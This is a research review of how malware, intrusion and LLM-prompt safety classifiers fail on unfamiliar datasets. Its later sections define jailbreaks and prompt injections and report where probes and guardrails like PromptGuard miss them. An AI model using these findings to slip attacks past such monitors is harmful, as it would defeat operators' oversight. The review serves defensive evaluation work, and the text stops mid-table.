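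At the Polytechnic of Porto, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, tested how well static detectors transfer between datasets that share an earlier EMBER format, with 2,381 numbers per file. They trained four kinds of tree-based model on EMBER and BODMAS combined. The table follows the LightGBM model that did best on held-back files from those two datasets:

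| Test files | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, held back | 97.5% | 91.3% | 0.998 |
| TRITIUM, threats found in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% | 0.998 |
| INFERNO, made with attack-testing tools | 86.5% | 81.9% | 0.977 |
| SOREL-20M | 35.5% | 14.8% | 0.949 |
| ERMDS, deliberately obfuscated files | 9.4% | 3.0% | 0.550 |

The detector transferred almost perfectly to one dataset and very badly to two others. Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results to changes of domain, changes over time and obfuscation. Time probably doesn't explain the poor result on SOREL-20M, because its files come from the same years as the training data, while those in TRITIUM are newer. SOREL-20M isn't inherently difficult either, since detectors trained on it catch over 90% of its malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Yang and colleagues'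 SOREL-trained trees also did well on BODMAS, so transfer between two datasets can work in one direction and fail in the other, perhaps because the larger collection is more varied.

A detector can have a high F1 even when it barely distinguishes malicious files from harmless ones. On ERMDS, the detector's F1 was 83.7%, slightly higher than on SOREL-20M, although its ROC AUC was close to chance. The paper lists 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files, but with those proportions an F1 of 83.7% would require a ROC AUC of at least 0.72, so the two counts are probably reversed. If they are, a program that flagged every file would have an F1 of 83.5%.

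Adding training data from another source can make a detector worse. Adding ERMDS to the training data cut the LightGBM model's detection rate on SOREL-20M from 35.5% to 6.0% at a 1% false positive rate. Vieira and colleagues think that ERMDS differs too much from the other datasets. If most ERMDS files are malicious, the model may have learned to treat features typical of that dataset as signs of malware, and harmless files in other datasets may share those features. Nobody has tested this explanation.

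The proportions of the two classes matter even more in *Malformer*, by Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026). Their detector represents each program as text, a graph of function calls, an image and a sound, and combines four neural networks that process these. They trained it and three other detectors on a public collection of about 200,000 files, then tested all four on a second collection, which held 18,872 files after they removed exact duplicates. Its harmless files came mainly from a clean Windows 10 installation, and its malicious files came from VirusTotal.

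Malformer's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 68.2%. Since 12,583 of the files were malicious, a program that always answered "malicious" would have scored 66.7%. The last column below is an estimate calculated from accuracy, detection rate and the number of files in each class:

| Detector | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection | Detection rate, second collection | False positive rate, second collection |
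|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformer | 98.3% | 68.2% | 88.2% | 72% |
| MalConv2 | 97.7% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 73% |
| MIDALF | 91.4% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 79% |
| Orthrus | 81.6% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 38% |

In the estimates, three of the four detectors flagged over 70% of the harmless files, and MalConv2 and MIDALF flagged a larger share of harmless files than of malicious ones. This is evidence against Howard and colleagues' suggestion that several detectors did badly because they tended to call files harmless, and against their reading of Malformer's high detection rate as a sign that its features transfer. Orthrus, the least accurate on the first collection, separated the two classes best on the second. The false alarms could come from a shortcut or from a training collection that contained few programs like those in a Windows installation.

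### From the sandbox to users' computers

Researchers usually train behavioural detectors on lists of a program's actions, such as creating files, recorded in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer set up for analysis. A detector that protects users has to work from recordings made on their own machines, called *endpoints*. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this difference matters in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*.

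The researchers' endpoint data came from an antivirus company's customers in over 100 countries and covered the first half of 2018. It contained about a million recordings of 25,000 harmless and 900 malicious programs, none of which the company's earlier checks could classify. The researchers also collected recordings of other programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. They trained detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

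The simplest of their three models, which counts pairs of neighbouring terms in a recording, did best on endpoints. The table gives its detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Trained on | Chinese sandbox | American sandbox | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sandbox | 95.0% | 70.4% | 16.7% |
| American sandbox | 48.5% | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| Endpoints | not tested | not tested | 49.5% |

All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is an average over the 20 best versions of the model, and the researchers used the test set both to pick those versions and to set the threshold. Even so, detection fell by more than three quarters when they moved a sandbox-trained model to endpoints. About 500 malicious programs recorded on endpoints were more useful for training than the 46,000 recorded in the Chinese sandbox.

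Kaya and colleagues found over 100 features that predicted malware in one sandbox but not elsewhere. For example, the Chinese web browser SogouExplorer appeared in the recordings of 9% of the training programs in the Chinese sandbox, all of them malicious. On endpoints, it appeared for only 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. The researchers believe that the sandbox's owner had installed the browser to imitate a typical Chinese computer. Malware that spreads by attaching its code to other programs then infected the browser. In the American sandbox, the music program Spotify had the same role. Attaching code to other programs is a sign of malware, but the name of the infected program depends on what else is on the computer.

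Recording length was misleading too. Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and stops early if it is, so very short sandbox recordings usually come from malware. The model learned to give short recordings high scores. On endpoints, short recordings were no more likely to be malicious than longer ones, and the model caught only 15% of the malware whose recordings had fewer than ten actions.

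Another experiment suggests that more detailed recordings give a model more chances to learn such clues. To make the recordings comparable, the researchers had kept only the kinds of action that all three sources recorded. When they let a model use the Chinese sandbox's full recordings, detection in that sandbox rose from 95.0% to 97.8%, but detection in the American one fell from 60.7% to 53.4%.

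### From one network to another

A network-intrusion detector classifies *flows*, summaries of connections between computers that include details such as duration and the number of bytes sent. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) used two collections of flows, UNSW-NB15 from Australia and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from Canada, both available with the same 43 features. They drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 harmless flows from each, so a difference in class proportions could not affect the comparison.

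One suspected shortcut is a feature called time to live (TTL). The sending computer sets this counter, often to 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router along the way lowers it by one. The value gives clues about the sender's operating system and distance. In UNSW-NB15, different machines generated the attacks and the harmless traffic, so a classifier can use TTL to predict the label without any information about what the traffic did.

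They removed suspicious features in three stages, trained XGBoost on the Australian flows each time, and tested it on both networks. The false positive rates in the first two rows are estimates calculated from F1 and the detection rate:

| Features removed | F1, Australian network | F1, Canadian network | Detection rate, Canadian network | False positive rate, Canadian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
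| TTL | 0.997 | 0.049 | 3.4% | 38% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 | 1.5% | 4% |
| TTL, packet lengths and three TCP features | 0.997 | 0.812 | 87.1% | 27% |

F1 on the original network barely changed, so it did not show which features would transfer. With only TTL removed, the detector flagged harmless Canadian flows at about 11 times the rate it flagged attacks. A detector that had only lost its useful features would flag both classes at about the same rate. Some features must have had the opposite relation to the label on the new network, as in the last row of the marker example.

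Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading information was spread over many features. But they never removed only the three TCP features, so those three features may have caused most of the failure. They also chose the final feature set by its score on the Canadian network, so 0.812 is an optimistic estimate for a third network. In any case, a false positive rate of 27% would make the detector unusable.

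The same features gave very different results in the other direction. A detector trained on the Canadian flows caught only 3.9% of the Australian attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that most of the Canadian attacks flood a target with traffic or try many passwords, so the detector learned to look for high volume, whereas many Australian attacks produce little traffic. The two collections share almost no attack types, so this test changes both the network and the kinds of attack, and a shortcut may have little to do with the failure. Calculating the detection rate for each attack type would help separate the two explanations.

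The study also tested RoBERTa, a language model that read each flow as text. Its F1 on the Canadian network was 0.658, slightly below the 0.667 that flagging every flow would have given. It flagged 78% of the harmless flows.

Failures like these are common. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work in which nearly perfect accuracy fell to chance on other datasets. However, some results called "cross-dataset" do not test transfer. *From Detection to Response* (2026) uses the term for accuracies of 99.84% and 95.30% on two datasets, apparently after training on each one separately. Such results show that a design suits both datasets, but do not measure how well a detector trained on one works on the other.

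### Shortcuts and other differences between datasets

A drop in performance on another dataset doesn't prove that the detector used a shortcut, because datasets also differ in their labelling rules, class proportions and difficulty. Some of these differences have large effects.

Class proportions are the easiest cause to rule out. They don't affect the detection rate or the false positive rate, so they can't explain why Malformer flagged 72% of harmless files.

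Labelling rules can also affect measured detection rates. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as malicious if more than five antivirus engines flagged it. When they left out programs flagged by between 1 and 19 engines, their endpoint-trained model's detection rate rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. Detection rates on two datasets could therefore differ by 17 points because one research team discarded disputed files and the other kept them. Labelling can't explain the fall from 95% to 17%, however, because Kaya and colleagues used the same rule for the sandbox and endpoint test sets.

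The mix of malware also explains part of that fall. The researchers resampled the sandbox test set so that each family was as common as in the endpoint test set. The sandbox-trained model's detection rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the recordings still came from the same sandbox. The further drop to 16.7% reflects both the change of environment and other differences, including harmless programs that were harder to classify. For example, updates to Microsoft's antivirus software made up nearly 8% of the harmless endpoint programs, and even the endpoint-trained model had trouble telling them from malware.

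A detector trained on the new source helps show how difficult that source is. On endpoints, such a detector caught 49.5%, so much of the loss would probably remain even without any change between training and testing. Endpoints may be easier than this figure suggests, because the training set was small and detection was still rising as the researchers added data. The detector trained on the new source should also use the same features as the one moved to it. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses all available features for tests within a dataset but only the seven shared ones for tests between datasets, so a drop between those two tests could come from the missing features alone.

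A better experiment would collect malicious and harmless files from both sources, A and B, and label them all by one rule. Researchers would then train two detectors on equally many files of each class:

| Detector | Malicious training files | Harmless training files |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | All from A | All from B |
| Mixed sources | Half from A, half from B | Half from A, half from B |

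Both detectors would be tested on the same malicious files from B and harmless files from A. If the detector with separate sources did much worse, labelling rules and class proportions could not explain the gap, because the test files would be identical. If it did worse than chance, it would probably be classifying files by traces of their source. Aghakhani and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment with swapped packers, where accuracy was far below chance.

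The detector with mixed sources would still have an advantage, because it would have been trained on malware from B and harmless files from A. Researchers could isolate the shortcut by changing only the suspected trace in a file or recording. For instance, they could replace "SogouExplorer" in a malware recording with another browser's name and check whether the score drops. The malware's behaviour would be the same, so any drop would have to come from the name.

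Removing one kind of trace may not improve detection much. Kaya and colleagues trained a model to represent recordings of the same program from the two sandboxes in similar ways. A separate classifier then identified which sandbox a recording came from with 74% accuracy, down from 94%, so the training removed much of this information. But detection on endpoints rose only from 20.0% to 21.6%. Differences between the two sandboxes were apparently a small part of the problem, and this method can't remove misleading features that both sandboxes share, such as malware stopping early in both.

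## Classifiers of malicious prompts under distribution shift

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents often screen incoming text with a classifier before the language model acts on it. Researchers train many of these classifiers on public collections of prompts. Each collection has its own style, and often all its prompts have the same label. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, while a widely used collection of emails from the energy company Enron counts as harmless. A classifier can therefore get a high score by recognising which collection a prompt came from, much as behavioural malware detectors learned the quirks of their sandboxes.

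### What the classifiers guard against

In a *harmful request*, the user openly asks for something the model should not provide, such as help with a crime. A *jailbreak* adds wording meant to get the model to ignore its safety training. A *prompt injection* is text meant to replace the instructions of the model's user or operator. An injection is *indirect* if the attacker hides it in data, such as an email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Some classifiers also screen for attempts to extract secrets, such as a password in the model's instructions.

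These attacks have little in common as text. A request to forward an email is normal if it comes from the user and malicious if it comes from a stranger's message, so a classifier may need to use a sentence's source as well as its meaning.

### A classifier inside the language model

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations as its features. The model splits a prompt into short pieces of text called tokens, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. The list for the last token can draw on the whole prompt. If r is that list, a linear probe computes

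F(r) = w · r + b

and flags the prompt if F is above zero. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b and leaves the language model unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, r has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters.

Probes are attractive because they use activations that the language model has to compute anyway. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for somewhat larger probes, which still have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model they monitor. It concludes that the model's activations already contain safety information in a form that simple classifiers can use.

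### Near-zero detection on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes recognise harmful requests from datasets they were not trained on. They used seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen series and at most 500 prompts from each dataset. Probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

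For the harder test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were HarmBench and AdvBench, which are entirely harmful, and Dolly, which is entirely harmless. Accuracy on an all-harmful set is the detection rate, and accuracy on an all-harmless set is 100% minus the false positive rate. The table shows three of the seven models:

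| Language model | Harmful training data | Accuracy, familiar data | Detected, HarmBench | Detected, AdvBench | False positives, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
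| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

No probe caught more than 44% of either harmful dataset. Larger language models didn't reliably help, since the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught at most 0.5%. For six of the seven models, the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless prompts. This suggests that the probes, like Atif and Ali's network detector, had learned a feature whose relation to the label reversed in the new data.

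### Questions and instructions

A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could rely on grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so the probe could learn that questions are harmful and instructions are harmless. It would then label most prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench harmless, because they are mostly instructions. It would also flag some of Dolly's harmless questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood.

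This explanation fits the near-zero scores well, but it can't fully explain the results, because BeaverTailsEval also consists mostly of questions and probes trained on it caught up to 43% of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. They had two collections of harmless questions, but used only Alpaca as harmless training data in the tests on new datasets. They could have added harmless questions to the training set, which would have made form a much less useful clue, or reworded HarmBench's instructions as questions and checked whether detection rose.

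### Word counts

Wang and colleagues argue more generally that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their first piece of evidence is that a much simpler classifier also does well on familiar data. Naive Bayes ignores word order beyond short phrases and adds up how strongly each word or phrase is associated with harmful prompts:

score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ log(P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless))

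The word counter's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm itself, because word counts alone can separate them so easily. But the comparison doesn't show that probes and word counts use the same information, because Wang and colleagues ran the word counter only on in-distribution data.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on four sources of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. Those based on counts of words or letter sequences caught only 6% to 27% of the new attacks, and the paper reports that one pipeline confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless. Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned on the same four sources, caught 66.5%, so it evidently used information that transferred better than word counts.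 However, it also flagged about 21 of the 100 harmless test prompts, compared with about 7 for the best word-based classifier.

Those 100 harmless prompts made up 3% of the test set, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.985. Majhi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.997 for a version of Gemma-2B trained on a random mixture of all nine sources. That mixture included the five test sources and probably many of the test prompts, so the score does not measure performance on unfamiliar data.

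*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with word-based classifiers. The probes clearly outperformed the classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set of prompts. On that set they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### How to make a bread

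Wang and colleagues' second experiment kept the form of harmful prompts and removed the harm. They had GPT-4o, a commercial language model, replace dangerous words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "harmless". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to change the phrasing as well. The probes in this table used Alpaca as harmless training data and the original version of the named dataset as harmful data:

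| Language model | Dataset | Originals flagged | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

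The probes mostly responded to something that remained after the harmful content was removed. The difference between questions and instructions can't explain this, because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of instructions. The probes must have relied on narrower habits of phrasing, or on the awkwardness of the cleaned text. The researchers had told GPT-4o to pick replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, giving "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

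The drop after paraphrasing suggests that phrasing matters, but the experiment lacks a control. GPT-4o's paraphrases may differ from the probes' training data, and the probes may label most such text harmless, as they did with HarmBench. Also paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would separate the two explanations. If the probes still flagged the paraphrased versions, they would be using some information about harm.

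The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a dataset of requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. This shows that changing the phrasing alone would not solve the problem, but it is not an estimate of the false positive rate in normal use, because few ordinary users write such prompts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that this pattern-learning is inherent to probing. They got similar results with three kinds of classifier and with activations from the first, middle and last layers. But in every check, the training data contained one harmful and one harmless source. If no harmless training prompt has the same form as the harmful ones, a probe can separate the two sets by form alone, without learning to distinguish bombs from bread. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether a probe can learn the difference by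 adding some of the cleaned prompts to the training set, labelled "harmless".

Wang and colleagues also asked three language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four standard datasets, so the researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but that probes fail to use this understanding. They did not ask the models about the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the comparison is incomplete.

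### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Max Fomin of the security company Zenity used much more varied training data in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). He combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract secrets and ordinary text. Of the 17 datasets left after he merged two similar ones, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless, and six contain both classes.

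A *leave-one-dataset-out test* means training the classifier on all datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Probes on the other three language models in the main comparison also lost between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy with and without the dataset in training:

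| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gaps are approximate because the two columns use different samples from each dataset. Enron contains only harmless emails, so the 17.4% that the probe flagged when Fomin left the dataset out of training were all false positives. Four of the other datasets in the table contain both harmless and malicious examples, so the gap is not limited to datasets whose identity reveals the label.

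The choice of language model also affected which attacks the probe caught. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of an agent's tools, out of the training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. In cross-validation, both probes had a ROC AUC above 0.99.

The ROC AUC of 0.912 is harder to interpret than the accuracies because it pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one ranking, and a score of 0.5 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. The threshold with the best F1 also varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so a threshold chosen on one dataset might not work well on another. For this reason, some evaluations fix one threshold for all datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one, called Gate AI, that combines leave-one-dataset-out testing with a single threshold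 set for a low false positive rate.

### Coefficient retention

Fomin also tried to identify which features depend on particular datasets. Single activations are hard to interpret, so he used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts the 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active for a typical token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

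Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after leaving out dataset i. The feature's *coefficient retention* is the smallest ratio between the two:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full probe, 3.8 without dataset A, 3.6 without B and 0.12 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.03. The retention is the lowest of these, 0.03, so the feature is important almost entirely because of C. Fomin found a real feature with this retention. It was active far more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but lost 97% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign, so the feature went from evidence of malice to evidence of harmlessness or the reverse.

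Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

A feature with low retention may still be relevant to malice. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a good sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Conversely, a feature can keep its weight because several datasets share the same flaw. Removing the 14 features barely changed the average ROC AUC on unfamiliar datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

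He also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so a probe has plenty of information about a prompt's source. Some of this information is unavoidable because the datasets cover different subjects, and any useful representation of text would distinguish an email from a coding question.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

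Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the probe to hide which dataset a prompt came from. Their overall effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

In the least successful remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets and removed them before training the probe. Detection on LLMail, a set of email injections, rose by 21.4 points, but detection on InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets apparently also carry information about attacks, so removing them helps with some datasets and hurts with others.

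### Comparison with production guardrails

Fomin compared his probe with two guardrail models from Meta, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, and with Llama-3.1-8B acting as a judge. The table gives detection rates after he set the probe's threshold to match each guardrail's false positive rate:

| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
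| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

PromptGuard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe did, although the paper's summary says that probes lead all three guardrails on these attacks at matched false positive rates. The probe does better only at looser thresholds. Fomin set those thresholds using the harmless test data, which an operator could not do. However, the guardrails' developers may have trained them on some of these datasets, while the probe was not trained on the dataset it was tested on.

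The judge's results depended strongly on its instructions. In a separate test on injections, four versions gave detection rates from 11% to 93%, with false positive rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. At least for injections, this weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a language model reliably recognises malicious text when asked directly.

### Collapse or a moderate gap

Wang and colleagues report a collapse and Fomin reports a moderate gap, but the headline figures use different measures. Both studies tested probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so one can compare their detection rates on the same two datasets:

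| Training data | Detected, HarmBench | Detected, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wang: ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang: BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Fomin: all datasets except the one tested | 42.8% | 90.8% |

The results disagree less than they seem to. Fomin's probe missed 57% of HarmBench, a failure few people would call moderate. HarmBench contributed only 400 of the 105,000 prompts, so this failure had little effect on the overall ROC AUC. Wang and colleagues give no ROC AUC, so their results don't show how much a different threshold would have helped.

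The remaining difference probably comes mainly from the training data. Fomin's datasets included both harmful and harmless instructions, so a probe could not separate the classes by form alone. They also included datasets closely related to the test data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection on the two combined fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This is like leaving out a malware family along with its close relatives. The lower figure is closer to the result for the better of Wang and colleagues' probes, although that probe also flagged 14% of Dolly, compared with 0.4% when Fomin left out Dolly.

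Fomin also had over a hundred times as many training prompts, so these two studies can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) offers weak evidence that quantity isn't decisive. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on only 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a small injection dataset, caught about 58% of HarmBench at a 5% false positive rate on Alpaca. JailbreakBench has harmful and harmless prompts on similar themes. The comparison is loose because RoBERTa is a fine-tuned text classifier rather than a probe, but a small training set with contrasts like these may be better than a larger one without them.

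### Unseen categories of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, got much better results when they left categories out of training instead of datasets. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to tell 1,483 jailbreaks from 13,735 ordinary prompts, all taken from two published sources. With a random split, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. When they left out each of five categories in turn and tested on that category, detection ranged from 92% to 100%, with a ROC AUC of at least 0.99.

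This is encouraging evidence that a classifier can recognise a new strategy in a familiar kind of text, but the test was easier than it sounds. Three of the five categories belong to the same broader group, so holding one out left similar categories in the training data. Another classifier assigned many of the category labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some examples of the "unseen" category were probably mislabelled and left in the training data. The jailbreaks also came from the same sources as the training data, so any features specific to those sources could still help the classifier detect them. Detection was lowest for the category that the researchers describe as most distinct from the others.

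Fomin's test by category suggests that the source of the prompts often matters more than the attack strategy. Leaving out all jailbreak datasets at once lowered detection by only one percentage point compared with leaving them out one at a time, and the result for indirect injections was similar. But his detection rates in these tests were only about 60% to 70%, far below those of Hawkins and colleagues. Even within one category, detection rates differed between datasets by 23 to 48 points.

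### Separate injection benchmarks

Akinrele and Gowda tested their detectors on two injection benchmarks held out of training. One pairs attacks with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. A word-based classifier got the highest F1 on that benchmark, although it had done worse than the fine-tuned language models on HarmBench. On the other benchmark, the best of the detectors they highlight for low false positive rates caught only 31% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

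They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 0.3% of attacks on the benchmark with suspicious-sounding harmless prompts. On the other, it caught more attacks than the trained detectors. Either result alone would have misled an operator about the scanner.

Training data can also overlap with these benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the developers of PIGuard, an injection detector, trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that others later used to judge it effective. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When the researchers placed the InjecAgent attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect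 it when the surrounding text was unlike the training inputs.

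## Withholding a verdict and retraining

Most of the detectors in these tests had to label every input, even when their training gave them little basis for doing so. An operator can also let the detector abstain on doubtful files or have engineers retrain it on newer examples. Both options take analysts' time, so the choice of which files to send them matters a great deal.

### From a misfit score to a p-value

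*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to decide when to distrust a malware classifier. Engineers usually retrain a classifier only after they notice poor results, but this method is meant to warn them before it starts making mistakes consistently. The method works on top of an existing classifier and has three steps.

The classifier first labels a new file, and a *nonconformity measure* then gives a score α for how badly the file fits that label. For a classifier with a linear boundary, such as DREBIN, α can be the negative of the file's distance from the boundary, so the files closest to the boundary fit worst.

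The second step compares α with the scores of n *calibration files*. These have known labels, belong to the class the classifier predicted, and were held back from training. The p-value is the share of files that fit as badly or worse, with the new file itself included in the count:

p = (1 + number of calibration files with αᵢ ≥ α) / (n + 1)

Suppose the classifier labels a file malicious, and 2 of 99 malicious calibration files fit as badly or worse. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The third step compares p with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, the system withholds its verdict because p is lower. If 60 of the 99 had fitted as badly or worse, p would be 0.61 and the label would stand.

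Barbero and colleagues developed a successor called Transcendent. Their formula leaves out the two added 1s, which would make the first p-value 2/99, or 0.02. With thousands of calibration files the difference is negligible, but the version with the added 1s comes with a guarantee. If a new file of some class comes from the same source as that class's calibration files, its p-value for that class will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This limits how often the system withholds a verdict on familiar files, but doesn't ensure that it catches unfamiliar ones.

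Each class gets its own threshold. Barbero and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the accepted calibration files while withholding a verdict on fewer than 15% of all calibration files.

### What Transcend and Transcendent set aside

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, Jordaney (2019) describes training DREBIN on the Drebin collection and testing it on another Android collection, Marvin. Transcend set aside 2,386 malicious apps (91% of those withheld) and 241 harmless ones. In a second test, he left a Windows family called Tracur out of the training data for a classifier that sorts malware into families. The p-values of Tracur files were all close to zero, although the classifier gave some of the files a probability above 0.5 of belonging to a known family. Tracur was truly new to the classifier, but the test covered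 only one such family and no harmless files.

Barbero and colleagues object that joining two Android collections made the first test too easy. They measured how much the malware's features differed between training and test data using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 697 for Drebin and Marvin but averaged 190 in their own data, which came from one source and changed gradually.

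Their data consisted of 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the first year and tested on the next 48 months. The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training file, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time, so they tried three cheaper ways to calibrate. The table gives the area under time for F1:

| Calibration | All files, no abstention | Accepted files, p-values | Accepted files, probabilities |
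|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of the original | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
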